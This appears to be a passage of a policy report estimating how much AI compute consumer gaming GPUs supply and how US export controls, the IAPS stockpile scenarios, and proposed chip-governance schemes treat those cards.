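Zimmerman and colleagues estimate that the project peaked at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about 10^18 operations per second. This figure counts "x86-equivalent" operations, the number an ordinary PC processor would need to do the same work. They estimate that each GPU performed 1.67 trillion actual operations per second, which they count as 3.53 trillion x86-equivalent operations. By these figures, the 280,000 GPUs supplied about 94 percent of the x86-equivalent total but performed 0.47 × 10^18 actual operations per second.

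The estimate is deliberately low. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, does 5 trillion operations per second, three times the assumed speed. If every volunteer had owned one, the GPUs would have reached 1.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Folding@home claimed about 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10^18 operations per second) in mid-April, in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*.

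News coverage compared these figures with those of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and found Folding@home several times faster, but the comparison is different for AI work. NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral* lists Summit at 148.6 petaFLOPS (0.15 exaFLOPS) on the standard 64-bit supercomputer benchmark but 3.3 exaFLOPS on lower-precision AI tasks. Summit had 27,648 data-center GPUs with matrix units, a tenth as many GPUs as Folding@home. Most volunteers' cards in 2020 probably had no matrix units, so lower precision would have helped them much less.

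The surge did not last. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a 2025 thread on the project's forum, a longtime participant recalls that people were enthusiastic for the first month and left when their electricity bills arrived. Another puts the number of active users since then at mostly 8,000 to 12,000, counting anyone who finishes one work unit a week. Bowman told *Ars Technica* in 2023 that the decline was due to rising inflation and energy prices, and to fading interest in the pandemic.

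By the end of October 2025, Folding@home was down to about 25 petaFLOPS, 1 percent of what it had claimed in April 2020. Other volunteer projects are also small. GPUGRID, which runs biomedical simulations on volunteers' GPUs, listed about 1,750 active computers in 2026.

A company that already controls software on many machines could reach more owners. In 2007 Sony added Folding@home to the menu of its PlayStation 3 console, and IPS News credits the console with bringing in 15 million users before Sony ended the program in 2012. That figure is probably a five-year total, since the whole project had far fewer machines running at any one time. Nvidia, or the owner of a large game store, could make a similar offer to PC owners. If 2 percent accepted and their cards were free 12 percent of the time, they would supply about 50,000 H100e on average.

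### What payment can gather

Ethereum paid for computing and attracted about 60 times as many cards as Folding@home. In the summer of 2022, shortly before mining ended, miners earned roughly $600 million a month, or about 5 cents per hour for each of 17 million cards. For a card of today's average speed, that equals about 70 cents per H100e-hour, which is less than the cost of owning and running an H100. An AI company could therefore afford to pay what miners accepted, if its work suited the cards.

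Most AI work suits scattered cards less than mining did. Each mining card worked alone and exchanged very little data with the network, which could check an answer almost instantly. An AI customer has to send a model to each card, which may not have enough memory for it, and trust a stranger with the data. It is also difficult to check that the stranger ran the right model. Five cents an hour would barely cover a household's electricity for an RTX 3060. Miners could accept so little partly because many had cheap electricity and ran their cards below full power.

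Rental marketplaces try to solve these problems. The owner installs a program that runs customers' jobs in isolation from the rest of the computer, and the marketplace passes on part of the payment. In 2025 Salad, which rents out idle gaming PCs, advertised more than 60,000 GPUs active each day. Vast.ai, where owners set their own prices, advertised more than 10,000, some of them data-center cards. Together these self-reported figures equal about 0.02 percent of the consumer stock, so even a tenfold expansion since then would bring the share to only 0.2 percent.

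Advertised totals can also be badly wrong when owners earn rewards for registering cards. In April 2024, attackers registered about 1.8 million fake GPUs on io.net, a marketplace that pays in its own cryptocurrency. Counting only cards that have recently finished a paid job would be much more reliable.

### Former miners in the AI business

The best-known miner to move into AI is CoreWeave, which began by mining Ethereum in 2017. In 2020 it lent about 6,000 GPUs to Folding@home, around 2 percent of the project's peak. It later became one of the largest companies renting out AI computing power, but it bought new data-center chips to do so. By the end of 2024 it was running more than 250,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia data-center models.

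HIVE, a Canadian company, started with more suitable hardware. It had mined Ethereum with about 38,000 Nvidia professional cards, including workstation models such as the RTX A5000, and began renting some of them out for AI after mining ended. It has since bought H100s.

Many of the miners now hosting AI mined Bitcoin, not Ethereum. Bitcoin mining chips can only calculate hashes, so these companies brought no AI compute with them. They contributed buildings with large electricity connections, which AI companies need and may otherwise wait years to get.

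Former Ethereum mining cards probably ran Folding@home briefly. In a forum discussion of the *Ars Technica* article, a participant noted that the project's output rose sharply in September 2022, when Ethereum mining ended, and fell again the following February and April. The participant suggested that miners had lent their cards for a while. The timing fits, but the later decline suggests that few miners were willing to keep paying for electricity without an income.

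### A stockpile in China

A government or large company that buys cards outright can use them all day and put them in one building. IAPS studied this possibility for China around 2024. It simulated how many cards a well-funded buyer could collect by 2035, then reviewed technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would work.

| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | IAPS's assessment |
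| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough to avoid provoking tighter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chip making mostly work and policy on gaming cards stays about the same |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the United States would probably react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, supplemented by illicit trade | Shows how much stronger policy could reduce the stockpile |

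IAPS concluded that a serious effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs over ten years. It estimated that better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about a factor of three.

The world market is large enough for a buyer to gather a million top-class cards. If 5 percent of the 44.8 million boards shipped in 2025 were in the top class, about 2.2 million such cards shipped that year. Buying a million in one year would take almost half of them and would be hard to hide. Over ten years at the same sales, a million cards would be less than 5 percent of the supply.

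IAPS's estimate that gaming GPUs offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar as data-center GPUs depends on the number format. At $2,000 for an RTX 4090 and $30,000 for an H100, the 4090 offers 5 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar but only 2.5 times as much at 16 bits with 32-bit accumulation. For training large models, IAPS expected data-center GPUs to be about three times as fast per chip as gaming GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. If a gaming card costs a tenth as much, it would provide 3.3 times as much training per dollar of purchase price in 2025 and twice as much in 2035. Electricity and server costs would reduce the advantage further.

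IAPS judged that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and arithmetic supports this. At the per-card speed measured on four RTX 4090s, 100,000 of them would complete GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 training operations in about 20 days. If slow links between the cards halved their efficiency, the run would take about 40 days. IAPS also expected that within five years the stockpile could train a model with as much compute as it then anticipated for GPT-5.

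But the stockpile would provide only about a fifth or less of the computing power IAPS forecast from AI chips made in China. IAPS concluded that a large effort to collect gaming cards would make sense mainly if China failed to produce enough chips of its own. Access to foreign cloud services or smuggled data-center chips would also make gaming cards less attractive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) examines the smuggling in detail.

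### Gaming cards already in Chinese AI servers

Some Chinese buyers already use gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI workloads, according to IAPS. It cites news reports that workshops add memory to the cards or reshape them to suit servers better, and that resellers stockpile them. IAPS does not say how many cards have been refitted.

Press reports from early 2024 described workshops refitting thousands of cards a month. At 5,000 a month, they would produce 60,000 in a year, or about 20,000 H100e if all were RTX 4090s. That is substantial for small companies and universities but only about 1 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The real number could be several times higher or lower, and it is not clear from the reports how long the workshops kept up this pace.

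Like former mining cards, refitted cards are already in the world total. But they change how much of it a single user can gather, because a card in a server is available almost all the time and its owner has already decided to use it for AI.

### What has changed since the IAPS forecast

IAPS expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reached the market in 2025, peaks at around 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost four times the RTX 5090's 210 trillion with 32-bit accumulation. A Chinese company that can get these chips has much less reason to build a cluster of gaming cards. But China still makes far fewer AI chips than its companies want, so gaming cards could remain useful to companies that can't get enough of them.

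The Chinese government has also begun to obstruct imports. IAPS's scenarios don't include this obstacle and instead limit the buyer through its budget and US policy. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation-type card that Nvidia had designed for China. According to the think tank IFP, Beijing may be restricting US chips to help domestic chip makers or to gain leverage to obtain the more powerful B30A from Nvidia. If it wants to help domestic chip makers, it is unlikely to back a large purchase of gaming cards.

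The supply of gaming cards has tightened too. PCWorld (2026) reported in March that AMD, Intel and Nvidia were putting more effort into AI products, and that Nvidia might release no new consumer GPUs in 2026. Together with the memory shortage, this makes a large stockpile more expensive. If the price of an RTX 4090 doubled to $4,000 and the H100 stayed at $30,000, the gaming card's advantage in 8-bit speed per dollar would fall from 5 times to 2.5 times.

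Leading AI companies have added computing power much faster than a stockpile could grow. When IAPS wrote, developers typically trained the most advanced models on tens of thousands of data-center GPUs. A million RTX 4090s would have exceeded any such cluster in peak speed, but they equal only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

IAPS judged gaming cards mainly by how well they could train large models. Companies now also spend a lot of compute on generating answers for users and on reinforcement learning. These tasks suit gaming cards better than training large models does, if the model fits in the cards' memory, so a stockpile could be more useful for them than IAPS's threefold speed penalty implies.

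## How chip rules treat consumer GPUs

The main chip rules that apply to gaming cards are US export controls, which cover only two GeForce models, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and a few workstation cards. Exporters can usually ship these without a license, because the rules make an exception for chips that makers don't sell for data centers. Most proposals for future rules would leave gaming cards alone, but one draft treaty would probably cover anyone who puts a few dozen of the fastest ones together.

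### The three tests

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, rewrote the limits on AI chips it first issued in October 2022. Under the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, exporters check a chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and whether its maker sells it for data centers.

Total processing performance (TPP) combines speed and number format. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the formula:

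TPP = peak trillion operations per second × bits per number

The rule calculates TPP from dense speeds and takes the highest result for any format. The RTX 5090 gets the same result at 4 bits (1,676 × 4), 8 bits (838 × 8) and 16 bits (419 × 16), because its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Its TPP is 6,704, since the rule uses the theoretical maximum speed. With 32-bit accumulation, the card does only 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give a TPP of 3,352.

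Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without a performance density test, a maker could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and sell them together.

The third test is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. If so, the strictest controls apply at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at 1,600 or more if the density is at least 5.92. Lighter controls apply to some slower or less dense data-center chips. If the maker neither designed nor marketed the chip for data centers, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies.

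The third test makes a big difference. Nvidia's L20, a data-center card for China, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090. To stay outside the controls, Nvidia limited the L20 to 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1. Nvidia's gaming card for China, made from the same design, is 2.5 times as fast. Without the third test, the strictest controls would also cover the RTX 5070, the most common card on Steam, which has a TPP of about 1,980 and a density of about 7.5.

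### Cards built to fit under the limit

The TPP limit of 4,800 equals 600 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.30 H100e. The table compares Nvidia's fastest cards, including its versions for China, with this limit.

| Card | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Over 4,800? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5080 | 450 | 3,600 | 960 | No |
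| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 1,008 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D (China) | 588 | 4,707 | 1,008 | No |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | 1,792 | Yes |
| RTX 5090D (China) | 594 | 4,750 | 1,792 | No |
| RTX 5090D V2 (China) | 594 | 4,750 | 1,344 | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 1,008 | 8,064 | 1,792 | Yes |

The previous top workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, is also over the limit, at about 5,800. AMD's RX 9070 XT is well under it, at about 3,100.

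Nvidia switched off some of the chip in the RTX 4090D, so the card has 456 tensor cores instead of 512. At 2.52 billion cycles per second and 512 operations per core per cycle, it performs 588 trillion operations per second, which puts it 2 percent under the TPP limit of 4,800. An owner can push the card's real peak over the limit by raising the clock speed slightly more than 2 percent, a small change by gamers' standards. This doesn't affect the card's status under the rule, because exporters calculate TPP from the advertised speed.

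The RTX 5090D is only 1 percent under the limit. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090, so Nvidia must be restricting its AI speed by some means other than removing cores. Similar restrictions have failed before. In 2021 Nvidia halved the Ethereum mining speed of many new gaming cards, but by 2022 mining programs could bypass the restriction completely. Researchers have also bypassed a limit on the matrix speed of the older RTX 2080 Ti. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done the same with the RTX 5090D.

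### The exception for high-end consumer cards

An RTX 5090 is over the limit, but a seller can still export it without a license. The 2023 rule created an exception for such chips, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* split off a second exception from NAC, called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

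License exceptions NAC and ACA are in section 740.8 of the export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Part 740*, December 2025 version). NAC applies to exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the buyer is. ACA applies to the rest of the world. Neither covers a chip that its maker designed or marketed for data centers and that meets the strictest thresholds. The RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition therefore qualifies, while the Server Edition, which has the same chip design, needs a full license.

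Under NAC, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. The notice must include the chip's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth, along with documents showing how the maker markets the chip. The exporter must also say whether the buyer will use the chips in a cluster and, if so, give the cluster's total TPP. BIS can then require a license. One notice can cover many shipments to the same buyer, up to a stated quantity and value.

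ACA requires a purchase order but no notice to BIS. It also covers transfers within China, so a reseller there who has legally imported an RTX 5090 can generally sell it on without telling BIS. This makes the notice less useful for tracking stockpiles, because BIS may learn only about the first buyer.

Neither exception applies when a separate rule requires a license because of who the buyer is or how the buyer will use the chips, so most sales to companies on the US government's Entity List do not qualify. IAPS had recommended denying the exception to listed companies, which the regulation already largely does, and to firms closely tied to them.

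The exceptions were very probably still in force at the end of 2026. In June, Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) told exporters to seek a license for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad unless a permitted exception, such as NAC, applied. In November, BIS issued a major rule that removed two other exceptions, for artificial intelligence authorization and for low processing performance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the technical thresholds for chips stayed the same.

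### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how much AI compute most countries could import. According to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, the rule exempted gaming GPUs and limited each of these countries to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and a separate rule in November 2026 formally withdrew it.

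Another rule from January 2025 affects companies that want to start making gaming GPUs. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls unless the designer has approval or the chip meets certain conditions. Nvidia and AMD have approval, but a new company with a large gaming chip would have to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule left fewer ways to do so.

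A third measure probably led Nvidia to redesign a gaming card. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker data-center chip, or any chip with similar memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Press reports put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 GB per second. The RTX 5090D exceeded this, and in August Nvidia released a second version with 1,344 GB per second and 24 GB of memory instead of 32. The RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese regulators later told companies not to buy, had 1,398 GB per second. BIS imposed the limit by letter and did not publish it as a general rule, so it is unclear whether it formally covers gaming cards, though Nvidia's designs suggest the company thought it might.

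In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China data-center chips that are much faster than gaming cards. The government now reviews applications to sell chips such as the H200 case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under this policy. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit for gaming cards, so a million of them would have the same 8-bit peak as 3.4 million RTX 4090Ds. The rule didn't change the treatment of gaming cards, but it gave Chinese companies that can get a license less reason to want them.

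### When gaming cards go into a data center

The November 2026 rule adds a limit for whole data centers. It requires a license to send covered chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that share workloads count together. About 760 H100s, 1,800 RTX 5090s or 2,300 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit.

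The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are covered chips because their total processing performance is over 4,800. License exceptions would not help, since the new requirement is in part 744 of the regulations, and section 740.8 bars their use for nearly all license requirements in that part. Unless BIS also changed that restriction, a cloud company that rents 2,000 RTX 5090s, its entire stock, to Chinese customers needs a license for its next shipment. The same company could install any number of RTX 5080s without a license under this rule, because they are not covered chips.

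The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US-owned company. A gamer in Singapore should still be able to buy an RTX 5090, because License Exception ACA applies there.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit controlled chips with a way to verify their location. As introduced, the bill defined those chips by their export classification, with no separate test for data-center use. Starting 180 days after it became law, it would therefore cover exports of the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the fastest workstation cards, even to countries such as Germany and Japan. It would not cover cards sold inside the United States. It would also exclude the RTX 4090D and both versions of the RTX 5090D, which Nvidia made for China, because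 they are under the export-control limit.

A location check usually works by timing a chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key its maker stored inside it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Tang and Tran report that early versions are accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Europe from China but not to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

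Nvidia has developed its own location software, though Tang and Tran say it appears limited to Blackwell-class chips. The RTX 50 series also uses the Blackwell design, but Nvidia made the software for data center operators. Gaming PCs would be harder to check because owners turn them off, use them offline and move them between homes. A missing response from a card would therefore be little evidence of where it is.

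Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed. The bill would extend export controls to cloud access without requiring new hardware. Tang and Tran describe it as a way to clarify BIS's authority over foreign customers who use chips inside the United States.

### Proposals for chips and treaties

Researchers have proposed several broader systems, and each treats gaming cards differently:

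| Proposal | Treatment of consumer cards | What the limit applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) | Outside its main scope | The chip |
| RAND, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) | Exempt if the card limits how it can be linked to others | The chip, to keep clusters small |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (2025) | Probably exempt | The chip, with rules that can cover a cluster |
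| MIRI, draft international agreement (2025) | No general exemption, but small numbers allowed | The cluster |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focused on AI chips for data centers. It proposed building secure hardware into these chips that could enforce export conditions, for instance by requiring a renewable license to keep running. It pointed out that consumer devices already have similar features. iPhones block unauthorized apps, and some online games check a security chip in the PC to stop cheating. Gamers accept these checks because they want to play the game, and might object to a check that only serves export policy.

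RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, responded to a request from BIS for technical ways to exempt chips from the controls. One idea, called "fixed set," would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a small group of partners that its maker has chosen. A gaming card with this feature could be exempt because nobody could build a large cluster from it. However, the idea is hard to apply to gaming cards because their only fast connection is the PCIe slot, which games also use. A strict limit on traffic could slow down games, while a loose one would not stop low-traffic training methods such as DiLoCo.

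Under flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each chip would have a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing, inside a case that reveals or responds to tampering. Governments could agree on new rules and update the processor without replacing the chip. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs, partly because a large purchase would be conspicuous, though a buyer who spread the purchases over ten years might still escape notice.

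The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one task. The draft's definition of an AI chip could include hardware repurposed for AI, so gaming cards would probably count. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals 38 RTX 5090s or 48 RTX 4090s.

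Such a limit would allow the 24-card run in *Puro-2B* outside a monitored facility, but not the 96-card run. The Pluralis-8B network would also count as a covered cluster, even though its cards were in many different places. A gaming café with 130 RTX 5070s might be covered too, even if no one had ever used them for AI. The treaty's drafters would presumably want to exclude the café, but an exclusion for cafés would give people an obvious way to hide a cluster.

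### Whether to exempt gaming cards

Privacy is the most common reason to exempt consumer GPUs, and the least intrusive rules are also the easiest to evade. Tang and Tran report a concern among experts that users could split a job across about ten clusters, so a limit would have to be ten times lower to catch them. For MIRI's draft, the lower limit would be 1.6 H100e, or four RTX 5090s. Some enthusiasts and many small research groups own that many, so enforcing it would mean inspecting or monitoring people who have done nothing unusual.

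Secure hardware would also raise the price of a consumer card by a larger percentage than that of an H100. If it added $50 to each, an average graphics board, which cost $637 in 2022, would cost 8 percent more, while a $30,000 H100 would cost less than 0.2 percent more. BIS could not handle licenses for ordinary cards either. IAPS puts BIS's yearly budget at $191 million before a requested increase, or about $4 for every graphics board shipped in 2025.

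Including gaming cards in chip rules would do little to control the training of frontier models, because the cards are still far too weak for it. Regulators have more reason to include them if they also care about fine-tuning and inference, but rules on exports or clusters would do little to limit either, since people need only one card and millions already have one. To prevent these uses, a government would have to control the models, or the services that offer them, more than the chips.

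Cards are also getting faster while the TPP limit stays at 4,800. Nvidia's second-fastest gaming model had a TPP of about 1,900 in 2020 (the RTX 3080), 3,100 in 2022 (the RTX 4080) and 3,600 in 2025 (the RTX 5080). If TPP keeps rising by the same percentage as in the last generation, the second-fastest model will pass 4,800 in two generations. If it rises as fast as it did from 2020 to 2022, that will take only one. BIS would then have to raise the limit, process notices for far more cards, or accept that Nvidia will design more cards to fall just below the limit.

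However, speed alone doesn't make a card useful for large-scale training. IAPS notes that data-center GPUs have been improving faster than gaming GPUs, and that makers have a commercial reason to keep it that way, since they earn more when companies buy data-center chips. IAPS adds that Nvidia would have a reason to make gaming cards better at AI if they became the only product it could sell to Chinese AI companies.

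The China versions are good evidence that makers design to a limit. The limit made the RTX 5090D only about 29 percent slower than the RTX 5090 at AI work, and a buyer can make up the difference with 41 percent more cards. A limit on clusters would remove that option in principle, but enforcing it would require finding the clusters. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as one fast home charger for an electric car, so power bills and satellite images would not reveal them.

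IAPS concluded that BIS should keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now and eventually replace it with a technical one. Chip designers could get around every technical definition IAPS knew of. A purely technical test can also catch the wrong products. CSET found that the thresholds already applied to 13 of Intel's Xeon processors, ordinary server CPUs that BIS probably never meant to control.

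Exempting individual cards makes sense for now, but exempting large groups of them is harder to justify. BIS could narrow that exemption without changing the rule, because NAC notices already cover clusters and memory bandwidth. It could use them to refuse a large order or a new card that is unusually good for AI.

### Cards already sold

New rules cannot add secure hardware to the 310 million cards already in use. The manufacturer has to build the secure processor and its keys into the chip or board, and a tamper-resistant case has to enclose them from the start. Owners would have to send their cards in for rebuilding, and nobody has a list of the owners. By contrast, a data-center operator could at least let inspectors seal a server it already owns.

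Nvidia could add some checks through its driver, the software that lets a PC use the card. But owners can keep an old version, modify the driver or disconnect the PC from the internet.

If a law required secure hardware from the start of 2028, older consumer cards without it would remain important for years. On the six-year survival curve, half of the cards sold at the end of 2027 would still be in use at the end of 2033. Chips without the hardware would become a small minority of the data-center stock much sooner, because that stock is growing fast.

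Nvidia's GeForce license does apply to cards already in use, but it is a weak control. Since about the end of 2017, it has forbidden using the driver in data centers, except for cryptocurrency processing. The ban covers the driver software, not the card. The license doesn't define a data center, and only Nvidia can enforce it. Thousands of GeForce cards are openly for rent on marketplaces, so the company evidently tolerates at least some commercial use. IAPS suggested that Nvidia also cancel the warranty and refuse support for cards in Chinese data centers, but a card already loses its warranty when a workshop replaces its memory and cooler.

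Nvidia's license may have more effect on how the export rules classify a card. Exporters who use the NAC license exception have to document that the maker doesn't market the card for data centers, and a license that bans data center use supports that claim. The test depends on what Nvidia intends when it sells the card, so a buyer who puts the card in a server doesn't change its classification.

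## How counting consumer GPUs changes the governed share

A rule that covers 71 percent of the computing power on dedicated AI chips covers about 42 percent once every gaming and workstation card is counted in full. If the cards are counted only for what they could do in practice, the rule covers about 67 percent for inference with small models, 70 percent for fine-tuning and 71 percent for training frontier models. These figures are for the end of September 2026. In early 2023, gaming cards had perhaps 25 times the total raw speed of the AI chips sold since the start of 2022, so including them made a far bigger difference.

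### A worked example

The calculation uses the formula for the governed share:

governed share = G ÷ (D + u × C)

As before, G is governed compute, D is compute on dedicated AI accelerators, C is the raw consumer total and u is its usable fraction. Suppose G is 12 million H100e, D is 20 million and C is 10 million:

| Usable fraction u | Compute counted (million H100e) | Governed share | Ungoverned compute (million H100e) |
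| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 20.5 | 58.5% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 40% | 18 |

At u = 1 the governed share falls by a third, while ungoverned compute more than doubles. The amount of ungoverned compute matters more than the governed share to a regulator worried about what people could do outside the rule.

Counting consumer cards lowers every governed share by the same proportion. In the example, counting them in full lowers a share of 60 percent to 40 percent, and would lower one of 90 percent to 60 percent. But the stricter the rule, the more the cards proportionally increase the compute it leaves ungoverned. A rule covering 90 percent of the AI chips leaves 2 million H100e ungoverned without the gaming cards and 12 million with them.

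### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

The most detailed public estimate of D comes from Epoch AI, which tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by model, so Epoch AI works backwards from the company's revenue:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from data-center computing. Epoch AI attributes roughly 80 percent of that to the H100, which at an average 2023 price of about $30,700 comes to about 1 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly data, which use a finer breakdown, add up to about 1.05 million for the same period.

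Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so using Huang's figures instead would add about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent of the total at the time.

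For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays its partner Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips. Amazon's large data centers set a firm minimum for the number of chips, but the central estimates rely on indirect evidence and a fairly small number of analyst estimates. For most individual chips and quarters, Epoch AI thinks the true number could be about 1.5 times higher or lower.

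Epoch AI explicitly leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs, though it notes that some people who work on AI use them. This sets u to zero because of the scope Epoch AI chose, and it makes no claim about how useful the cards are.

Epoch AI also rounds sales of Nvidia's lesser data-center cards down to zero. The main one is the L40, which has the same chip design as the RTX 4090. The consumer total also omits these cards, because the current figures for graphics boards exclude data-center products. But Epoch AI's calculation still counts the revenue from them as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023. At $30,700 per H100, the midpoint of $2.5 billion equals about 81,000 H100s. If an L40 cost $8,000, the same revenue would represent about 310,000 cards, with a combined speed of about 57,000 H100e. Rounding the L40 to zero may therefore make D too high, but the error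 is tiny either way.

### A total for September 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, up from more than 15 million in its January count. Much of the difference is because the January count's Nvidia data stopped in late October.

No newer total is available, but one can be estimated from recent growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the 8-bit speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the same finding, says that year ended in the second quarter of 2026. Chip makers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so 2.6-fold growth brings the total to about 31 million a year later. If chips take one quarter to install, those 31 million were running at the end of September, the date of the consumer estimate.

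Total sales by that date were higher. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chip makers would have sold another 7 or 8 million H100e in the third quarter, bringing the total to about 39 million.

News reports can use figures that are well out of date. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centers held about 20 million AI chips "today." That figure is very probably Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

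### What a rule might cover

Several figures from Epoch AI suggest realistic values for G. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A rule that bound only these five companies would cover most of D. A US law on data centers could cover about as much, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022. Inspecting only the 86 sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* would cover about 44 percent.

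The calculations below use 71 percent. With D at 31 million H100e, G is 22 million, assuming the five companies' share has not changed since the end of 2025.

C is 21 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 11 to 32 million. It follows Epoch AI's definition of an H100-equivalent, except that *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* rates chips without 8-bit support by their 16-bit speed. Applying that rule here could affect only the oldest gaming cards and would lower C by 2 percent at most.

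### The usable fraction for each kind of work

The usable fraction depends on how much of the stock's speed is on cards with enough memory, how fast those cards run compared with their H100e rating, and how much of the time someone can use them. Multiplying the three gives u:

| Workload | Speed on cards with enough memory | Speed compared with rating | Availability | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
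| Training a frontier model | 15% | 50% | 2% | 0.15% |
| Fine-tuning a small model with adapters | 50% | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| Inference with a small model | 80% | 100% | 12% | 10% |

The table's figure for frontier training is based on cards with at least 24 GB of memory, the minimum in the Pluralis run. Slower 16-bit arithmetic and slow links cut their speed by about half. The 2 percent availability figure is a guess between the 0.1 percent of the stock that Folding@home reached and the 5.5 percent that Ethereum mining reached.

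An owner can fine-tune or run a small model without lending the card to anyone, so the other two rows include every owner. Both rows are based on the assumption that a card is switched on and idle 12 percent of the time. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes a card with about 12 GB of memory, and running it takes one with about 8 GB. The estimates that such cards account for 50 and 80 percent of total consumer GPU speed, respectively, are judgments based on the mix of cards people own.

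The table below applies these fractions to the rule that covers 71 percent of the AI chips:

| Workload | Usable consumer compute (million H100e) | Ungoverned compute (million H100e) | Governed share | Governed share, high u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer cards ignored | 0 | 9.0 | 71.0% | |
| Training a frontier model | 0.03 | 9.0 | 70.9% | 70.6% |
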